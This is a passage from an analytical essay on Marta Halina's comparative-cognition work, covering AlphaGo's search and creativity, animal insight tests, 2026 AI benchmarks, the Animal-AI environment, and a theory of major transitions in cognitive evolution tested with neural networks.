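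Q is the average result of the simulations that included the move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the move's prior probability, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the number that have tried any move from the same position. The constant c, which DeepMind set to 5, controls how much the program explores. Everything after Q is a bonus for moves that an expert would probably play, and it shrinks as the program tries a move more often.

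An invented example with two legal moves shows how the program can come to choose an unlikely move. Move A has a prior of 0.8 and move B a prior of 0.2. The constant c is 1, and an untried move has a Q of 0. Every simulation through A returns 0.1, and every simulation through B returns 0.6. Both moves start with a score of 0, and the program breaks the tie by trying A first because it has the higher prior.

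| Simulations so far (invented example) | Score of A | Score of B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 4, B 0 | 0.42 | 0.40 | A |
| A 5, B 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 | B |
| A 5, B 1 | 0.43 | 0.84 | B |
| A 5, B 13 | 0.67 | 0.66 | A |
| A 6, B 13 | 0.60 | 0.66 | B |

The program tries A five times before B's bonus grows large enough for it to try B. B gives better results, so after 20 simulations the program has tried A 6 times and B 14 times. AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often, here B, rather than the move with the best average, because an average over a few simulations can be a fluke. If the most-tried move isn't also the one with the best average, it searches for longer.

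Halina describes the prior as the probability that a move will lead to a win, but it is the predicted probability that a human expert would play the move. The correction helps Halina's argument, because the search then starts from moves that human experts would probably play and can end by choosing a different one.

### Planning inside a single game

Halina counts this search as a form of mental scenario building. AlphaGo can simulate a move without playing it, compare several lines of play, and abandon those that lead to losses. The exploration bonus also leads it to try moves to which the policy network gives lower probabilities, so it does more than repeat what worked in training. Daniel Dennett called organisms that test hypotheses internally like this "Popperian creatures", after the philosopher Karl Popper.

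AlphaGo lacks domain-general understanding. Its networks receive only a description of a 19 × 19 board, made up of 48 grids of numbers that record features such as the colour of each stone. They learned under one set of rules, which gives White 7.5 points to make up for moving second. Human players can usually adapt to variants such as Tibetan Go, in which a player earns extra points for occupying all four corners, and the Korean variant bangneki, in which the loser pays a fixed sum for every ten points of the margin. AlphaGo cannot play these variants successfully. Silver and colleagues ran into a similar limit when they gave other programs a head start. They had to use a non-standard handicap system because the value network had learned only from games in which White received 7.5 points.

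The search is more adaptable than the networks. An engineer could change the fast playouts to count the corners, and half of each evaluation would then follow Tibetan rules. The networks would still evaluate positions by the old rules until someone retrained them, whereas a human player only has to hear the new rule. AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by the same method, without human games, but DeepMind had to train it separately for each. Halina points out that what it learned about one game would not help it with another.

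Halina still thinks AlphaGo may have achieved the most radical of Boden's three kinds of creativity. People can combine old ideas in new ways, find something new within an existing conceptual space, or, most radically, transform the space itself. A conceptual space is a disciplined way of thinking that a social group knows and values. AlphaGo changed how professionals think about Go, although many people had thought that machines could not transform a conceptual space. Halina suggests that AlphaGo has an advantage partly because of the aids people use to learn the game. Proverbs and standard sequences make Go easier to learn, but they can also cause functional fixedness, so that a player no longer sees what the second line of the board could be good for.

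Halina's claim that AlphaGo is "responsible for" transforming the conceptual space of Go is about the program's effects. AlphaGo had no proverbs to reject, and it chose legal moves in a game whose rules stayed the same. The conceptual space was that of professional players, who transformed it by studying AlphaGo's games. Halina's wording is compatible with this objection, but it describes the creative product and gives little information about the process.

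### Is tree search like imagining?

Mental scenario building is easy for a machine to achieve. For decades, chess programs had simulated moves before playing them. One of these programs, Deep Blue, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If looking ahead is enough, Deep Blue had this capacity too, so it does not set AlphaGo apart. AlphaGo differs in searching more selectively. Silver and colleagues report that it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its 2015 match against the European champion, Fan Hui, than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. They suggest that this is perhaps closer to how people play, but Halina's criterion does not require selective search.

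AlphaGo's programmers also supplied the rules of Go, so every simulated move changes the board exactly as the real move would, whereas a raven has to learn how string behaves, and its expectations can be wrong. Antikythera's *Other Minds*, a book chapter that contrasts AlphaGo with hunting spiders, adds that AlphaGo keeps no memory of its plans and does not model its opponent's psychology. The claim about memory is overstated, since AlphaGo keeps the relevant part of its search tree from one turn to the next. AlphaGo does lack a model of its opponent's psychology, but a bird pulling up a string has no opponent to model either.

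MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, answers the objection about rules. It learned a model of each game from experience and planned by searching within that model. It matched AlphaZero's strength at Go and also learned dozens of Atari video games. DeepMind gave it the legal moves in the actual position but not in the positions it simulated, so its simulations could go wrong, as a raven's can.

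MuZero does much less to meet the criterion of domain-general understanding. DeepMind trained a separate system for each game, so Antikythera's description of MuZero as general enough to play any game applies to the learning method, not to a trained system. Each system's model also learned to predict only what matters for choosing moves, such as rewards and the likely winner, so it need not represent the stones on the board, let alone properties that would carry over to another game.

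The phrase "mental scenario building" is close in meaning to "imagination", a word that Shevlin and Halina had warned in 2019 against applying loosely to programs. Halina uses her phrase more carefully, because she describes the mechanism, leaves open whether the process is conscious, and explains where the comparison to animals fails. But "mental" suggests more than the evidence supports, and "internal simulation" would have made the same point.

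### Do animals meet the standard?

There is strong evidence that AlphaGo lacks domain-general understanding, because anyone can check what its inputs leave out. The evidence that birds have this understanding is much weaker. Betty may have followed an inherited routine, string-pulling may depend on watching the food approach, and only Guillem among Seed's rooks solved every trap tube. Halina writes cautiously of capacities "believed to be operating in animals". The criterion still usefully describes what insight would require, but some of the animals that inspired it may not meet it either.

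The birds and AlphaGo also faced different kinds of novelty. Researchers choose problems that their animals are unlikely to have met before, while AlphaGo had played millions of practice games before it faced Lee, so individual positions were new to it but the type of problem was not. In an interview with the podcast Many Minds (2020), Halina discussed Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to whoever has them and ideas that are new in history. AlphaGo's best moves, on the other hand, were new in history, whereas experiments on insight only require a bird's solution to be new to the bird.

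Some critics think people judge machines unfairly. Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, argues that commentators treated Go as a game of creative intuition until AlphaGo won, and as mere mathematics afterwards. One writer explained AlphaGo's surprising moves as "statistical analysis at scale", and another argued that the program isn't intelligent because it has no consciousness. Krašovec replies that it would be just as odd to dismiss Lee's play as neurochemical activity.

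This criticism mostly does not apply to Halina. Psychologists developed both criteria for animals before AlphaGo existed, and neither requires consciousness. Halina also credits AlphaGo's way of playing with its own strengths and does not treat it only as a poor copy of animal thought. The criticism would apply to anyone who accepted a single clever performance as proof that a crow understands but demanded evidence of transfer before saying the same of a program.

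Carchidi (2022), in *Do submarines swim?*, finds a double standard with the opposite effect. Carchidi argues that people study the mind less rigorously than they study the rest of the body, so they underrate human thought and then see too much of it in AlphaGo. The paper cites the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who objected to DeepMind's claim that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, started as a blank slate. Its designers had built in tree search and the structure and symmetries of the board. This supports Halina's view that the program's knowledge is specific to Go. Built-in knowledge does not disqualify the program, however, since Carchidi holds that people are also born with rich mental structure.

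### Applying the criteria to the systems of 2026

Halina's 2021 conclusion is about game-playing programs, so applying the two criteria to the general-purpose models of 2026 goes beyond Halina's claims. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests the ability to handle unfamiliar problems more directly than Go variants do. It consists of turn-based game environments that come without instructions, so players must explore, infer the goal, model how the environment works, and plan. The games avoid language and require only very basic knowledge. People could solve all the environments, but frontier AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026.

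By November the gap had largely closed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize results in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. This is much better evidence of domain-general understanding than anything AlphaGo did. The scoring compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take, so blind trial and error would not earn a high score.

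The standard result is the better guide to what the model can do alone, since the adapted setup may have contributed to the other score. Neither score rules out earlier practice on similar games, which animal researchers would want to exclude. Signature testing could help here if researchers kept a game's rules but changed its appearance, to see whether the model starts to make new errors. The benchmark is also an imperfect test of insight, because players have to act to discover the rules. A high score is evidence of efficient learning, but not that the model found a complete solution before it acted.

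Mathematics offers a stronger case of a creative product. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in the theory of how hard problems are for computers. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) explains the rough idea that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is enough. More exactly, it is as hard as any problem whose answers are easy to check to tell whether some solution satisfies nearly all the constraints or every solution satisfies only a tiny fraction.

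The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called it "some crazy recursive construction". Aaronson (2026) published these remarks in *The Mathocalypse* the day after the release. The proof also comes with a computer-checked version, so it is novel, surprising and valuable.

The process behind the proof is harder to judge. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), an analysis of OpenAI's released proofs, quotes a summary of the AI's reasoning. According to the summary, an existing theorem provides less than the proof needs, and a further argument must fill the gap. This looks like checking a plan before carrying it out, but such a summary does not show how many other plans failed first.

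It is also unclear whether the proof transforms a conceptual space or finds something new within one. *What the Machine Invented* traces part of the advance to a new component that changes the random noise in a test so that an existing theorem applies unchanged. In 2018, Boaz Barak, Pravesh Kothari and David Steurer proposed more complex tests for the same purpose but could not fit them together. By Boden's definitions, the new component looks more like a discovery within an existing space. But AlphaGo's moves also fell within an existing game, and they changed Go only because professionals studied them and gave up old beliefs. Aaronson wrote that humans apparently understood almost none of the newly released proofs yet, so complexity theorists had barely begun to find out whether this proof would change how they think.

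## Animal tests for machines, and machines as models of animal minds

Halina has also helped to build a virtual laboratory where researchers can give machines the kinds of test they give to animals. In 2019 Matthew Crosby, Benjamin Beyret and Halina announced the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which computer programs attempted tasks adapted from animal research. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), including Halina, explained that such tests were needed because developers mostly tested AI systems on tasks identical or very similar to those used in training, so a high score was weak evidence that a system could handle anything new. The organisers therefore kept the competition tasks secret from the more than 60 entrants.

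### One task in the arena

The programs act in a simulated three-dimensional arena. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), including Halina, describe a later version in a paper also called *The Animal-AI Environment*, published in final form in 2025. The arena is a fenced square 40 units wide. The agent is a ball one unit across that sees only what is in front of it and can move forwards or backwards, turn, or stay still. It earns a reward by touching green or yellow balls. Touching a red zone reduces its reward and ends the game. The agent also loses a little reward at every step, which encourages it to act quickly, as hunger does for a laboratory animal.

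One task tests object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist. The agent first sees a green ball in the middle of a red zone. Then its view goes black while the ball rolls behind a wall on the left. An agent that heads for the place where it last saw the ball will run into the red zone and fail, so passing rules out that strategy. But an agent could still pass without representing the ball at all, by following a rule such as "if no reward is in sight, look behind the nearest wall". A researcher could test for this rule by adding more walls and letting the agent see which way the ball starts to roll.

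Failure is ambiguous too, because an agent might keep track of the ball but steer badly. *Just aware enough* (2026), an article on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, warns against relying on isolated successes when the aim is to learn how a system copes with variation. The project offers more than 12,000 object-permanence tasks, and researchers can change the colour or position of a wall in the arena with a line of text, so signature testing is much easier than with a rook.

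### How the programs compare with children

The full testbed has 900 tasks, arranged in ten levels of 30 tasks with three variants each. The first level only requires the agent to fetch food in an open arena. Later levels add obstacles, periods of darkness, hidden rewards, choices between quantities, and blocks that serve as tools. For comparison, Voudouris and colleagues used the results of 59 children aged 6 to 10, who had each played four tasks per level.

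The two best competition entries, Trrrrr and ironbar, beat the children at fetching food and roughly matched them on the second level, choosing between rewards, but the children did significantly better overall. Voudouris and colleagues also tested Dreamer-v3, a 2023 program that learns a world model and plans with it. They trained it on one variant of each task before testing it on all three, so unlike the competition entrants, it had practised a third of the test. It would still have placed only 25th of 64, while a program with fixed, hand-written rules would have placed 27th.

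That hand-written program also did well on the level called "Internal Modelling", in which the lights go out at intervals. Its success is a good reason not to infer an ability from the name of a test. The levels on causal reasoning, numerosity, and object permanence with working memory were hard for every agent and for the children. Children of that age know that a hidden ball still exists, so these tasks must also require something else, perhaps skill with the controls or memory under time pressure.

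The competition entries date from 2019, and today's most capable general-purpose systems work quite differently. Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested three language models that accept images (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*. The models attempted the 40 tasks in the children's study by writing short scripts, such as an instruction to turn 90 degrees and go forward ten units. They passed some tasks on the first two levels but very few on the later ones. The children did better on every level, and the models never outperformed the ten best competition entries.

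The set-up explains some of this gap. A model received one picture after each script finished, so if it turned all the way around, it could miss a reward at its side. It could write at most 30 scripts per task. It also started each task afresh, while the children could learn as they went.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this experiment with the models of 2026, but related tests suggest rapid, uneven progress. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, presented at a 2025 conference, reported that leading models performed near chance on several classic animal tests. In *CheeseBench*, Bugaud (2026) turned nine rodent experiments into maps made of text characters, and the models had to work out each goal from rewards. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 86.7 per cent, against roughly 78.9 per cent for rodents. In a maze that requires remembering which arms have already been visited,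 it scored 100 per cent, while the best of the smaller, openly available models scored 10 per cent.

The comparison with rodents is rough. Bugaud used each model's best result from three ways of drawing the map and estimated the rodent scores from experiments with different procedures. In the water maze, a rodent must learn where a platform is hidden underwater, but the text map marks the platform. A simple program that reads the map and moves to the mark always succeeds, so a model can pass without the spatial learning that the original experiment measures.

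Models do less well when they have to navigate by sight. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had models steer a four-legged robot using pictures from its camera, while a separate controller handled the walking. The eleven tasks included finding a red ball behind obstacles and returning to the start after the markers along the route had vanished. Claude Mythos Preview did best, averaging 54 out of 100. Newer models generally did better, but they still failed at tasks that required stable spatial memory. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) reports that three models solved only 6 of 150 visual mazes, and proposes presenting the same mazes in words to distinguish visual problems from planning problems. The Animal-AI tasks need the same control, because a low score in the arena could reflect either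 kind of problem.

### Programs as theories of animal behaviour

Researchers can also use a program as a theory of how an animal works. Voudouris, Cheke and Halina argued for this approach in a 2024 article, *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*. Drawing on that article, Voudouris and colleagues write that modelling can make theories of animal behaviour more precise, and that the modelling of animals is still at an early stage.

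A verbal theory can leave out details that a program needs in order to run. A psychologist can say that a rat learns by association to press a lever without specifying what the rat perceives, how long it remembers, or how much each reward changes its behaviour. A programmer modelling the rat has to specify all three. Researchers can then compare the program's behaviour with an animal's, use the mismatches to revise the theory, and design new experiments for both the program and the animal.

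In an Animal-AI version of the lever experiment, the agent must press a button and then collect the reward that appears beside it. Voudouris and colleagues gave this task to two programs that learn from rewards. PPO, a standard learning method, adjusts its actions directly according to which ones led to reward, while Dreamer-v3 also learns a world model. Each practised for two million steps. PPO never learned to press the button when it practised only the full task. When it began practice right in front of the button and then started gradually further away, it solved some versions but still did not clearly beat an agent that moved at random. Dreamer-v3 learned either way and did better with the gradual training, which resembles how trainers shape an animal's behaviour.

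"It learns from rewards" therefore covers at least two hypotheses with different predictions. But a program that behaves like an animal may still work differently, and learning speed is an obvious check. Seed's rooks had 20 trials on each of their last two tubes, so a program that needs millions of steps is a poor model of how Guillem learned, even if it eventually makes the same choices.

### Five ways to organise a nervous system

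Halina has also worked on how animal cognition evolved. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) starts from the idea of a "major transition", a change that affects what a lineage's descendants can evolve. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry had applied this idea to events such as the origin of chromosomes and of multicellular life.

Other researchers had proposed that the transitions in cognition were new abilities, such as language or imagination. Barron and colleagues think this leads to a dilemma. If an ability was useful straight away, ordinary natural selection explains it and the special concept of a transition is unnecessary. If it mainly benefited distant descendants, its origin is a mystery, because natural selection does not favor traits for benefits that come much later.

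They therefore look for changes in how information moves through the nervous system and what memory it has available. Such a change can spread because it does an old job more cheaply, and new abilities can follow much later. For example, a brain that sends signals back through the same neurons takes more time but avoids the energy cost of extra layers. The same loops can keep a signal active after its cause has gone, which makes new kinds of working memory possible. Barron and colleagues describe five architectures:

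| Architecture | Example | How information flows | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Hydra | Through local links, with no brain | Fast coordination of a larger body; simple learning |
| Centralised | Flatworm | Mostly one way, from the senses through a brain to the body | Combining the senses; generalising |
| Recurrent | Insects | In loops, with later stages influencing earlier ones | Linking events separated in time |
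| Laminated | Birds and mammals | Through several loops that run in parallel and interact | Predicting the results of actions over different timescales |
| Reflective | Humans | Along routes that the system can itself represent and change | New mental routines; efficient use of symbolic language |

The sequence is "cumulative but not progressive". Each architecture depends on earlier ones but is not inherently better than them. A nematode, for example, can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal.

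Barron and colleagues do not say where AI stands in this scheme, so ranking current AI at the level of an insect or a mammal goes well beyond what their paper supports. They allow that the concept of an architecture could apply to other information processors, and note that ordinary computers already have reflection, since a program can rewrite its own code, though few do. Language models are hard to place because a typical model computes each word in one pass through its layers, which looks centralised, but then uses that word as input for the next, which is a kind of loop.

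Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, argues that Barron and colleagues' list starts too late. Before neurons existed, unspecialised cells already coordinated the behaviour of a whole body, and Nejad Kourki calls the origin of this ability "transition zero". The criticism is fair by Barron and colleagues' own standard, because if the organisation of information flow matters more than any particular ability, there is no obvious reason to begin with the neuron. Nejad Kourki presents the proposal as an extension of their account, and accepting it would not overturn that account.

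### Testing the transitions with neural networks

Because brains do not fossilise, Halina's group used artificial networks as evidence. Voudouris, Barron and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition*, built 800 networks to represent three of the five architectures. Feed-forward networks, which stand in for centralised brains, took in a whole string of letters at once. Recurrent networks moved through the string step by step, carrying information forward. Some recurrent networks also had gates that control how much past information they keep, which makes training more stable. To imitate lamination, the team split the inner layers of some networks into two channels that joined only at the end.

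Each network judged whether strings of 12 letters obeyed an artificial grammar. The team used seven types of grammar, generated 500 correct and 500 incorrect strings from them, and kept some for the test. In the simplest type, only certain letters can follow one another. In the most complex, the first letter limits which letters can come fifth, and the fifth limits the ninth. The table shows the estimated percentage of test strings that each kind of network classified correctly on the simplest grammar and the three most complex. The estimates are adjusted for differences such as network size.

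| Grammar | Feed-forward | Plain recurrent | Gated recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly local (simplest) | 96.5 | 95.5 | 97.8 |
| Monadic second-order | 86.8 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Context-free | 92.5 | 91.6 | 95.5 |
| Context-sensitive (most complex) | 92.8 | 93.2 | 96.5 |

Gated networks beat feed-forward ones on all seven grammars, and their lead was largest, at 3.7 points, on the most complex. Plain recurrent networks did worse than feed-forward ones on five of the seven. Lamination made little difference on the simpler grammars and lowered scores by up to about half a point on the three most complex.

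Voudouris and colleagues compare the difficulty of training recurrent networks to the barrier that makes evolutionary transitions rare. But that difficulty also weakens the claim that recurrence itself helps, since a consistent advantage appeared only in networks with gates. The strings were also short enough to allow shortcuts. On the most complex grammar, a network that processes five letters at a time only has to check whether the first and last can go together, and recurrent networks did best on average with a five-letter window.

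The result for lamination is weak evidence against the theory, because Barron and colleagues define lamination as parallel systems that interact, and these channels did not interact until the final layer. The team accepts that lamination may need extra coordination mechanisms, or different tasks, before it helps. A more basic limit on all the results is that the networks learned but did not evolve. The experiment therefore shows that architecture affects what a network can learn, but leaves open whether it changes what a lineage can evolve next.

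### A periodic table of intelligence?

Halina has proposed a "periodic table" of intelligence, and the five architectures are an obvious candidate for its basis. Chemists order the elements by a single property, and an element's place in the table helps predict how it will behave. Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in his table for undiscovered elements.

The transitions account supports a few predictions that researchers can test. For example, an animal whose brain has few loops should struggle to link events separated in time. But the account has only five entries, all drawn from animals, and no gaps from which researchers could predict an undiscovered kind of mind. Barron and colleagues themselves describe the transitions as a branching tree.

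Computers fit the scheme badly. In animals, reflection comes last and builds on the earlier architectures, but a computer can rewrite its own program without anything like the parallel loops of a mammal's brain. The order of the transitions may therefore be specific to animal history. A table that covered machines would probably have to treat the architectures as separate features, so that a system could have the fifth without the fourth. Such a table could include combinations found in no animal, and Shevlin and Halina's suggestion of new psychological concepts would be most useful for those.
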